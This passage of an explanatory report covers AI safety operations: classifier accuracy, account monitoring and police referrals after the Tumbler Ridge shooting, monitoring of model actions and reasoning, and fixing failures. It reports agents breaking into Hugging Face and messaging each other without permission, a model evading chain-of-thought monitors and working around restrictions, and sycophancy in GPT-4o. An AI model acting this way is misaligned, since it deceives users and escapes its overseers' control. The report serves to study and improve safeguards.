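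Three early users reported results that can't be compared directly because they measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags, which measures how often those flags are right but not how much abuse the classifier missed. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which accounts for missed cases but not false alarms. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.

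The most important figures in the card are the detection rates for different groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. An overall detection rate would have hidden this gap. If the test images resemble real ones, a company that uses the classifier now knows that it protects Black children less well, and can lower its cut-off, add other checks or press OpenAI for better training data.

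ROOST notes that the classifier is also weaker on the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. It adds that the card explains why accuracy in a test can differ so much from accuracy in use. For the classifier in the example of 10 million conversations, 99.9% of flags would be right on a test set that is half harmful, but fewer than 1% would be right in use, where one conversation in 100,000 is harmful. A customer that planned its staffing from the test figure would have far too few people to review the flags.

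These commentators have some ties to the classifier. ROOST was a launch partner whose software connects to it, and one of Rodriguez's co-authors, Camille François, works at ROOST. But they are right that publishing has exposed OpenAI to criticism that its competitors avoid. Those companies publish nothing, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers treat Black children better or worse than OpenAI's does.

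Publishing test results matters more for abuse-image classifiers than for fraud classifiers. Any researcher can write a few hundred scam requests to test a fraud filter, but possessing abuse images is a crime in most countries, so almost nobody outside a few authorised bodies can check OpenAI's numbers. The card calls for shared, independent tests of these systems, and ROOST has begun studying how accurate the existing tools are.

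## Monitoring use and deciding when to act

A classifier that blocks an answer sees one conversation and has a second or two to decide. Monitoring is slower and covers whole accounts, and it can lead to someone losing their account or being visited by the police. In the bank case, monitoring caught the fraudster only after 140 messages, but no other layer caught him.

### From an alert to a ban

An alert starts with a score from a tool that looks for violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several such tools, including classifiers, models that reason about a conversation, and digital fingerprints of known files. Software can then group the scores by account, because several weak signals can together be strong evidence. Suppose there is one scammer for every 10,000 honest users, and a score above 0.60 is three times as common in a scammer's exchanges as in anyone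 else's. One such exchange raises the odds that the user is a scammer from 1:10,000 to 3:10,000. Ten of them would raise the odds to about 6:1, if they were independent (3¹⁰ is about 59,000).

High scores on several exchanges from the same user are seldom independent evidence. A crime novelist's exchanges all score high for the same reason, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Grouping exchanges works better when it brings in a different kind of evidence, such as the names of eleven banks.

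Human reviewers at OpenAI then read the flagged conversation, its context and the account's history. They can dismiss the alert, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

The table gives one reasonable set of standards for each step. It isn't any company's policy.

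| Step | Evidence to require | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | One high score, or several weak ones on the same account | Staff time, and a stranger reads private messages |
| Warning | One probable violation | Annoyance |
| Temporary restriction | One clear violation, or a pattern of probable ones | Days of lost work |
| Ban | A serious violation that a reviewer has read in context | Lost records and perhaps lost income |
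| Report to the police | Signs that the person may really hurt someone | Officers at an innocent person's home |

The blocking rule for classifiers also explains why more severe steps need stronger evidence. A step is worth taking when the chance that the user is guilty exceeds B ÷ (M + B), where B is the cost of acting against an innocent user and M is the harm that acting would prevent. If a warning costs an innocent user £5 and prevents £200 of fraud, the chance of guilt needs to exceed only about 2.4%. If a ban costs £500 and prevents £2,000, it needs to exceed 20%. Most people would want far more certainty before a ban, either because they think a wrongful ban costs more than £500 or because they object to punishing anyone on a one-in-five chance.

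Intermediate steps are useful because without them staff have to choose between doing nothing and banning the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes some that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

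Users can appeal against OpenAI's enforcement decisions. An appeal does little good unless the user learns the reason for the ban and someone other than the first reviewer decides the appeal. Appeals also help the developer estimate, roughly, how often it bans users wrongly. If it bans 10,000 users, 300 appeal and 60 win, at least 0.6% of the bans were wrong, but the true share could be many times higher because many innocent users will switch to another company's model instead of appealing. Reviewing a random sample of bans would give a better estimate.

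No appeal can undo a visit from the police.

### How many alerts people can read

Suppose a developer has 40 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases. A review takes 12 minutes, and one case in ten needs another hour, so the average is 18 minutes. The team can handle 800 alerts a day:

40 × 360 minutes ÷ 18 minutes = 800

Suppose also that 40 accounts a day contain something the team would act on. The cut-off for sending an alert affects how many of these accounts reviewers see.

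| Cut-off | Alerts a day | Real cases among them | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8,000 | 38 | 400 |
| 0.70 | 3,000 | 34 | 150 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 26 | 40 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 12 | 8 |

With 40 reviewers, the developer has to set the cut-off at 0.80 and miss 14 real cases a day. A cut-off of 0.70 would find eight more of them but require 110 more reviewers. The number of missed cases is therefore a result of the staffing budget, not of a judgment about how many are tolerable. To base the cut-off on harm, a developer would have to choose the acceptable number of misses first and then hire enough reviewers to meet it.

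Halving the time for an ordinary review raises capacity only to 1,200 alerts a day, since the long investigations still take an hour each. It also leaves reviewers less time to read the context that the software missed, which is part of why they are needed.

A backlog of alerts can also delay urgent reviews. When an attack is in the news, many people ask a chatbot about it, and alerts might rise to 1,000 a day. If reviewers can handle 800, the backlog grows by 200 a day and after ten days amounts to two and a half days of work. That delay hardly matters for a spammer but could be fatal if someone is planning an attack for tomorrow. Reviewers should therefore take the most serious alerts first, regardless of when they arrived.

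### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. DW reports that she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. About 25 people were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned an account of hers in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

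O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI's automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police because it did not find "credible and imminent planning".

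The decision seems to have been close. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral, according to the Canadian outlet CP24 (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson is a law firm relaying press reports while calling on OpenAI to disclose more, so this version deserves some caution.

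OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the force confirmed in Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI also discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. A drawback of banning a user without reporting them is that the developer loses sight of someone it is worried about and nobody else starts watching them.

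The press has since reported some of what she discussed. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes further allegations about weapon accessories and violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If these reports are accurate, the refusals failed as well as the monitoring.

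### The standard before and after

According to Edelson, OpenAI's policy called for a referral when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

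OpenAI's main standard for referring an account has barely changed. In April 2026, OpenAI still described it as an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But the attack came more than seven months after the ban, a longer gap than "imminent" usually suggests. If OpenAI would now refer that account, its staff must either interpret "imminent" much more broadly than before or require much less evidence of it. An outsider can't tell which from the published wording.

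The claim is also hard to test because OpenAI already knew what the user went on to do when it concluded that the new criteria would have caught her. A fairer test would have reviewers apply the criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025, without knowing what happened later, and count how many they would refer. The new standard would look like a clear improvement if they referred this account and nine others, but much less so if they referred it and 3,000 others.

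When a developer loosens its criteria for referral, it should apply the new criteria to cases it closed recently. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", so at least some of that work came before the shooting. It is unclear whether OpenAI had the looser criteria in place early enough for such a review to matter in Tumbler Ridge.

O'Leary's letter also committed OpenAI to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, getting better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassessing the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence. The last commitment matters for the staffing problem because a looser referral standard has no effect on cases that reviewers never see.

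### Whether the standard should be lower

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Nobody can be sure of that, because officers who visited in June 2025 might have found a teenager who had committed no crime. But the police can check things that OpenAI can't, such as whether a person has access to guns or has threatened anyone before, which is a good reason to tell them about cases that look uncertain from a chat alone.

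A rough calculation also supports a lower standard. Suppose a needless police visit does £20,000 of harm, counting distress and police time, an attack does £50 million, and a report has a one in five chance of preventing it. Reporting a real attacker is worth £10 million on average, so the developer should call the police whenever the chance of an attack is above 0.2%.

At that threshold, 499 of every 500 borderline reports would concern someone who was never going to attack anyone. The calculation assumed that the police would follow up every report properly, but they couldn't do that with so many. If the volume of reports cut the chance of preventing an attack from one in five to one in a hundred, the threshold would rise to about 4%. The right threshold therefore depends on how many reports the police can handle, which they know and OpenAI doesn't.

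The privacy objection would remain even if the police had unlimited time. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the problem as protecting the public while also protecting people from surveillance by companies and governments. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Someone with violent thoughts who expects to be reported may stop talking, and the chatbot then can't suggest seeing a doctor or calling a helpline. OpenAI has also warned, in a statement Edelson quotes, that officers turning up unannounced could distress a young person.

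OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument in cases of suicide risk. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Instead, it may notify parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. This approach is harder to apply to violence, because the person closest to the user may be the intended victim.

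A company can make false reports even when it acts in good faith. A novelist drafting a killer's diary can be mistaken for a killer, and anyone with access to a former partner's laptop could type threats into that partner's account.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a farmer in Brazil accused of telling ChatGPT, over two months, about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was playing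 out a story. The referral may have saved a child's life, but a developer that reports a user should send both sides of the conversation.

OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that reports of child abuse material, by contrast, go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews them and sends them on to the police. A similar body for threats of violence could receive reports from many developers at a lower standard, check them against each other, and decide which ones deserve a visit. The comparison is limited because an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, while a violent conversation requires a guess about the future. Such a body would also expose more private conversations to more people. Even so, it seems better than asking each company to choose between calling the police and telling nobody.

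### What OpenAI discloses about referrals

OpenAI first indicated the scale of its referrals to law enforcement in October, when it announced that it had made more than 200 between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries received the reports, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The number could reflect a careful standard, a lax one, or a shortage of reviewers.

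OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to news coverage of the Brazilian case and of a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Brazilian referral falls outside the quarter in question. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have entered it around 20 June, and OpenAI must have referred him before that.

A fuller account may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly Community Safety Reports, covering July to December 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but hasn't committed to publishing counts by country, numbers of bans or error rates. The most useful details would be how many cases reached the deeper investigation, how many of those OpenAI reported, and what the police found.

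OpenAI already publishes comparable figures for child-safety reports and government requests. *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, and 28 emergency requests, but gives no figure for violence referrals. *Report on Government Requests for User Data* covers the previous six months, when OpenAI received 75 content requests and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. Governments start all of the content and emergency requests, so these figures don't show when OpenAI decides to go to the police itself.

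### Monitoring what the model does

Since September, OpenAI has also watched for cases where the user has done nothing wrong but the model takes an action nobody authorised, such as using a password it finds. Classifiers check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools in public deployment, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. The system resembles the one OpenAI uses internally.

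Constantin reported in August that the internal version's classifiers read the model's activations at every token, aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and add about 20% to the computing needed. That is far more than the 1% Anthropic estimates for its weapons classifiers, though the two systems do different jobs. For the public version, OpenAI mentions only a "significant compute cost".

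OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It hadn't been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A developer that monitors only the models it considers dangerous is unprotected when it underestimates one.

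Thirty minutes is quick for a person, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. An alert after half an hour could still come in time to interrupt an attack that takes days, but it would be far too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. An alert also doesn't stop anything by itself. In the incident of 20 September, the job ran for more than two hours after monitoring had detected the problem.

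The public system stops the task first, which is sensible because a pause is easy to reverse and so needs less evidence than a ban. When a ChatGPT or Codex user can review the paused action, they are often the right person to ask because they know what they gave the model permission to do. But if people set two million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly paused one in 2,000, users would have to approve a thousand harmless tasks a day, and those who saw this often would start approving without reading. Deployers' tasks stop without any such review, so their software should save its work and alert someone.

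### Reasoning that gives less away

Much of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, because a model planning something forbidden often writes the plan down. Astra is less likely than Sol to write such plans down, and it can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It infers from this that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, since Astra would still have to write out a complicated plan. That is plausible for Astra, but it may not hold for more capable models, which can probably do more without writing down their steps.

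Less informative reasoning also makes a fall in alerts harder to interpret. Suppose a monitor with no false alarms catches 90% of an old model's violations, raising 90 alerts, and 60% of a new model's, raising 45. Alerts have fallen by half, but violations have fallen by only a quarter, from 100 to 75.

Developers can estimate a monitor's catch rate by telling a model to misbehave in a test and counting how often the monitor flags it. The estimate is imperfect because misbehaviour on request may look different from spontaneous misbehaviour. The estimate should still accompany any claim that a new model sets off fewer alarms.

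The sensible response is to rely less on what the model writes and more on records of its actions, on its activations, and on limits to what it can access. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought. It treats monitoring as a second line of defence behind alignment, and Astra's results are a good reason to keep monitoring secondary.

### What monitoring can't see

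A developer can monitor only the traffic that reaches its systems, and can later investigate only what it has kept. Some business customers want the developer to keep no record of their conversations. Classifiers can still check each message as it passes, but nobody can look back over two days of traffic. If the developer in the bank case had kept no records, it would never have noticed the 140 messages. The developer could instead keep only the classifier scores and delete the text. The scores would show that something was wrong with the account, but the reviewer couldn't read the messages.

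Deleting data protects privacy but can destroy evidence. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Premier David Eby said in a statement from the B.C. government (2026) that police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by AI and social media companies. Preserving records also raises the question of who may read them. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province asked for the attacker's conversations and OpenAI refused.

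A developer can see conversations with its model even if they are encrypted in transit, because the model has to process the text to answer. But the developer can't see conversations on other encrypted services. If a person asked a chatbot two innocent questions and planned the rest with friends on an encrypted messaging app, the developer would see only the two questions.

Developers also have trouble telling users apart when they reach the model through another company's product. A tutoring company, for example, may send the messages of 50,000 pupils through one account. The developer can't tell whether ten worrying messages came from one pupil or ten, and banning the account would cut off all 50,000. The deployer can help by attaching a scrambled identifier for each pupil, which would let the developer group messages without learning any names. The deployer also has to do some monitoring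 of its own. Anthropic, for instance, describes comparing images uploaded to its own products with databases of known abuse material, which leaves open what happens to images that arrive through another company's product.

Offenders can also spread their work over many accounts. The fraudster in the bank case could have sent five messages from each of 28 accounts, and no account would have come near a limit of 25 suspicious exchanges a week. Finding him would require linking the accounts through something they share, such as a payment card, a device or an odd phrase.

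The first sign of misuse often appears outside the developer's systems. Anthropic's investigators watch social media and hacker forums and compare what they find with activity on Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described banning a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of copied academic work and an index that favored Russia. A request to write a post about national sovereignty would look harmless on its own.

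Linking accounts also requires the developer to collect and compare more information about all users, and the links can be wrong. Students in one hall of residence may share an internet address, so a developer that linked accounts by address could ban thirty of them for one student's fraud.

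## Correcting tests, rules and models after a failure

Banning an account stops one person. The developer still has to find out why that person succeeded, because the same approach will work for the next one. A sound correction has five steps:

1. Contain the harm.
2. Find out which layer should have caught the failure.
3. Decide whether the rule, the test, the threshold, the safeguard or the model was at fault, and correct that.
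4. Add the failure to the permanent tests.
5. Check that the correction hasn't led to needless refusals.

The third step is the easiest to skip, because retraining the model always looks like a serious response.

### A parcel scam with six possible causes

In this invented incident, a parcel company tells the developer in the bank case that someone has used its assistant to write 300 text messages. Each asks the recipient to pay £1.45 for redelivery on a web page that collects card numbers.

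Staff ban the account, save the conversations and give the parcel company the wording so it can warn its customers. They also lower the fraud classifier's cut-off from 0.80 to 0.70 for messages about deliveries. This will block some genuine delivery notices, and an emergency measure can easily become permanent without an end date, so they set the change to expire after two weeks.

They then run the saved conversations through each layer separately. The right correction depends on what they find.

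| What staff find | What was at fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The rule forbids only messages "as if from a bank", and every layer followed it | Rule | Extend it to any organisation the recipient would trust, then relabel the tests and update the classifier |
| The rule covers parcel companies, but every test prompt names a bank | Test | Write prompts about parcels, taxes and energy bills, and measure the failure rate before changing the model |
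| The classifier scored the messages at 0.76 | Threshold | Recalculate the cut-off using the new count of missed scams |
| The classifier would have scored them at 0.93 but doesn't run in the new mobile app | Safeguard | Switch it on there, and check every other route to the model |
| The model refuses at first but gives in after forty messages | Model, and probably the tests | Retrain it on long conversations, and test it on them |
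| Monitoring raised an alert, which waited four days for a reviewer | Human review | Hire more reviewers, or put such alerts higher in the queue |

A correction based on a wrong diagnosis can seem to work. Suppose the rule was at fault, but engineers only retrain the model to refuse requests for parcel scam texts. Those scams would stop, but the rule would still allow a fraudster to pose as the tax office. If the fault was instead that the classifier wasn't running in the app, the same retraining would stop the parcel scams but leave the app unprotected against other kinds of fraud.

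When a failure has several causes, the developer should correct the rule first, because the test labels and the classifier's instructions depend on it. The developer should correct the test next, because without a correct test nobody can tell whether retraining has worked.

Sometimes a failure occurs even though every part worked as intended. A developer that requires a model to refuse 98% of scam requests has accepted that some scams will get through. If the parcel texts are among them, there is no defect to find, and staff should ask whether 98% was high enough.

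### Regression tests and needless refusals

A developer runs a regression test on every new version of the model to check that an old fault hasn't come back. The test needs more than the fraudster's exact request, because a model can learn to refuse only that wording. Suppose the developer writes 80 variants with different companies, languages and excuses, uses 40 in training and keeps the other 40 for testing. The model might write the scam for 31 of the 40 test prompts before retraining and for 3 afterwards.

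The developer also needs to test the fix on harmless requests that look similar, such as a small shop drafting a real redelivery notice or someone asking whether a text is genuine. On 200 of these, the fix raises needless refusals from 4 (2%) to 26 (13%). If 30,000 such requests arrive each month, that adds 3,300 needless refusals a month.

The developer trains the model again, this time to refuse only when the message sends people to an unofficial page that asks for card details. The model now writes 5 of the 40 scams and needlessly refuses 7 of the 200 harmless requests. The rise in needless refusals from 4 to 7 could easily be chance. This version is probably better, since the classifier may catch the scams that the model still writes.

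### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can fail even when nobody makes a forbidden request. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

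OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and completed the fix. These steps worked well as containment.

OpenAI's first account of the cause, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account on 2 May explained that OpenAI had combined several changes because each had looked like an improvement when tested separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

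The update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no release test measured it, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), pointed out that the Model Spec had an entire section against sycophancy. In the terms of the parcel case, the model and the tests were at fault, rather than the rule.

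OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked, because the user trial partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in such a trial even if its answers have got worse. The testers' doubts deserved extra weight because they didn't depend on what users liked.

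Still, one tester's unease can't be enough to stop a release, since someone will probably find something odd about most models. A better response is to turn the doubt into a test. Staff could have written 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan, then counted how many of the plans the old and new versions endorsed. If the old version endorsed 14 and the new one 71, staff could have weighed that result against the user trial. Writing the test might have taken a day or two.

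### How OpenAI changed its releases

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or personality, could block a release even when they were hard to measure and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI didn't specify in either account who could block a release or how strong a doubt had to be.

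The company also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Outsiders can't easily tell what these tests look like now. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's models, has no section on sycophancy. Its closest test is for emotional reliance, in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and a grader checks every reply. That test would miss a model that praises a terrible business plan without encouraging attachment. The Model Spec tests that OpenAI published in March should also cover sycophancy, but they include only a few examples for each rule.

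The same card describes a decision much like the one in April 2025, but with the evidence reversed. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unacceptable replies tripled from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate the discrepancy.

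This decision is easier to defend than the 2025 one. OpenAI checked the trial for bad replies as well as user satisfaction, and it deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult. The new version also scored higher than the model OpenAI was using in May (85.2%). But conversations about self-harm are a small share of use, so a short trial could miss even a tripling, and OpenAI didn't publish the trial's size. Outsiders can't tell whether the test or the model was at fault until OpenAI explains the discrepancy.

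The August version of Sol also did worse on sexual content. OpenAI corrected a different layer this time, adding a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic material from reaching users. This is quicker than retraining, but it protects people only where the safeguard runs.

### After the Hugging Face incident

During the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI had left off the classifiers that block risky cyber activity because it wanted to measure the most the models could do (OpenAI, 2026). Monitoring was also missing, because OpenAI had underestimated the model and was mainly watching the work it considered riskiest.

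The two gaps need different corrections. A capability test has to run without refusals, but a monitor that only watches for break-ins could have run during the test without affecting the measurement.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates the effect of the missing layers. ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. The monitoring estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour.

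People had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, staff repaired the affected service and restarted the evaluations without diagnosing the behaviour that had caused the outage. The leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. By 8 July, the agents were communicating again.

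OpenAI then deactivated the research model that had driven the attack and paused all runs in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It decided case by case which runs could restart. The two-week pause in training covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It was also responding to the early evidence about Astra.

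OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because it stops staff from letting the activity run until they are certain the alert is real. But in the incident of 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI described the rule, the job ran for more than two hours after a person had begun looking into the alert. That alert may not have counted as one of the most severe. If it did, staff were not yet following the rule.

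OpenAI also built a regression test from the incident, using the hardest tasks. The original evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In the regression test, Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of trials and Astra in none. Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it didn't avoid those targets just by giving up.

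The Preparedness Framework was the last thing to correct. It required safeguards for a High model mainly before release, so a research model that OpenAI never meant to release could fall outside them. In August, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as deployment, and that it would revise the framework.

Other developers could learn from the incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

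### When to test again without a new model

Test results can become outdated even if the model stays the same. The table lists five changes that should prompt new tests, using the bank's help line as an invented example.

| Change | At the help line | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Added tools | The assistant can now move money | Unauthorised payments, and hidden instructions in emails |
| Longer tasks | It works on a disputed payment for two days | Whether it keeps to its permissions when it gets stuck |
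| New user group | The bank opens accounts for 13-year-olds | Every prompt whose right answer depends on age |
| Changed safeguards | The bank rewrites the standing instructions | Jailbreaks and needless refusals, on the whole system |
| Shift in use | More customers in debt write about despair | Conversations about self-harm and debt, based on recent ones |

OpenAI's estimate of a hundredfold difference shows how much safeguards and instructions can matter. Agents using a very large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the incident, and some tried riskier strategies as they went on. A test that stops after an hour may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave on a task that lasts two days.

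Teenagers are an example of a new user group. OpenAI published its first test results for users under 18 on 6 August 2026 and described the performance as strong. Twelve days later, it announced a teen version of ChatGPT. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some got worse. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, but this triggered no alerts.

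These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because the company had tested the model's replies without the outer safeguards, and parental alerts depend on software outside the model. A developer that adds a feature for a new group has to test that feature as well as the model.

A shift in use is the hardest change to notice because nobody decides to make it. OpenAI said people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more within a year, but that it hadn't made such advice a primary focus before the GPT-4o failure. In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, compares the update with the August version using new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. To notice such shifts sooner, a developer could sort a random sample of conversations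 by subject each week and run new tests whenever a sensitive subject's share doubles.

Updates under an existing name need the same care. In August, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant one model in ChatGPT's ordinary chats and an older one in Codex, so a deployer that looked up results by name could easily have used those for the wrong model. 杨 (2026), in *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级*, reports that OpenAI's October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna strengthened the models' safety training, let ChatGPT build interactive tools inside its answers and allowed it to begin answering while still reasoning. The update covered chats, but Codex kept its existing models.

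*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) shows that OpenAI reran a wide range of tests, from jailbreaks to mental health. The company also reported whether the models obeyed restrictions and respected warnings, which the August card for GPT-5.6 had not covered. When Sol met a restriction in the warnings test, it worked around it and finished the task 28% of the time, compared with 34% for its predecessor. Luna did so 15.9% of the time, compared with 27%. This example shows a developer treating an update as a release, though it isn't a case of retesting for new features alone, because the models had changed too.

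### Why old failures give little warning of new ones

Regression tests are worth keeping because old faults do come back. On OpenAI's test for sexual content involving minors, the score of ChatGPT's default model rose from 82.9% to 99.1% with an update in May 2026, then fell to 93.9% with the next update in June. Some of the drop may be due to chance, but the test gives developers a reason to investigate it.

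Passing a test built from a past failure is much weaker evidence that nothing new will go wrong than that the known fault is fixed. If a developer fixes each model until it passes, every model it releases will have passed, including any that later fail in some other way. The developer has often also trained the model against the same failures. After July, OpenAI stepped up training against cheating on impossible tasks and against following unauthorised instructions from other agents. Astra's perfect record on the test built from the incident is therefore good evidence that OpenAI fixed a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

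New failures tend to involve behavior that the old tests had no reason to cover. A test set built from OpenAI's mistakes before April 2025 would have contained many dangerous requests and probably no bad business plans. Finding new problems takes methods that don't start from a list of known failures, such as new red-teaming, open-ended audits of replayed conversations, early trials with volunteers, and attention to testers who sense a problem but can't yet explain it. When OpenAI tests for jailbreaks, it reruns old attacks and then tries new ones.

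A developer can measure how far its tests lag by counting how many of this year's failures the test set from a year ago would have caught. If it would have caught 5 out of 20, the developer should expect users, journalists or victims to find most of next year's failures.

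## Who sets the thresholds and who checks them

A company usually sets the safety thresholds it has to meet. OpenAI defined its Critical level, concluded by 1 September that Astra had reached it, and then decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders can now check some of this work, and new laws make large developers follow what they publish, but hardly anyone outside a company can change its thresholds.

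### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

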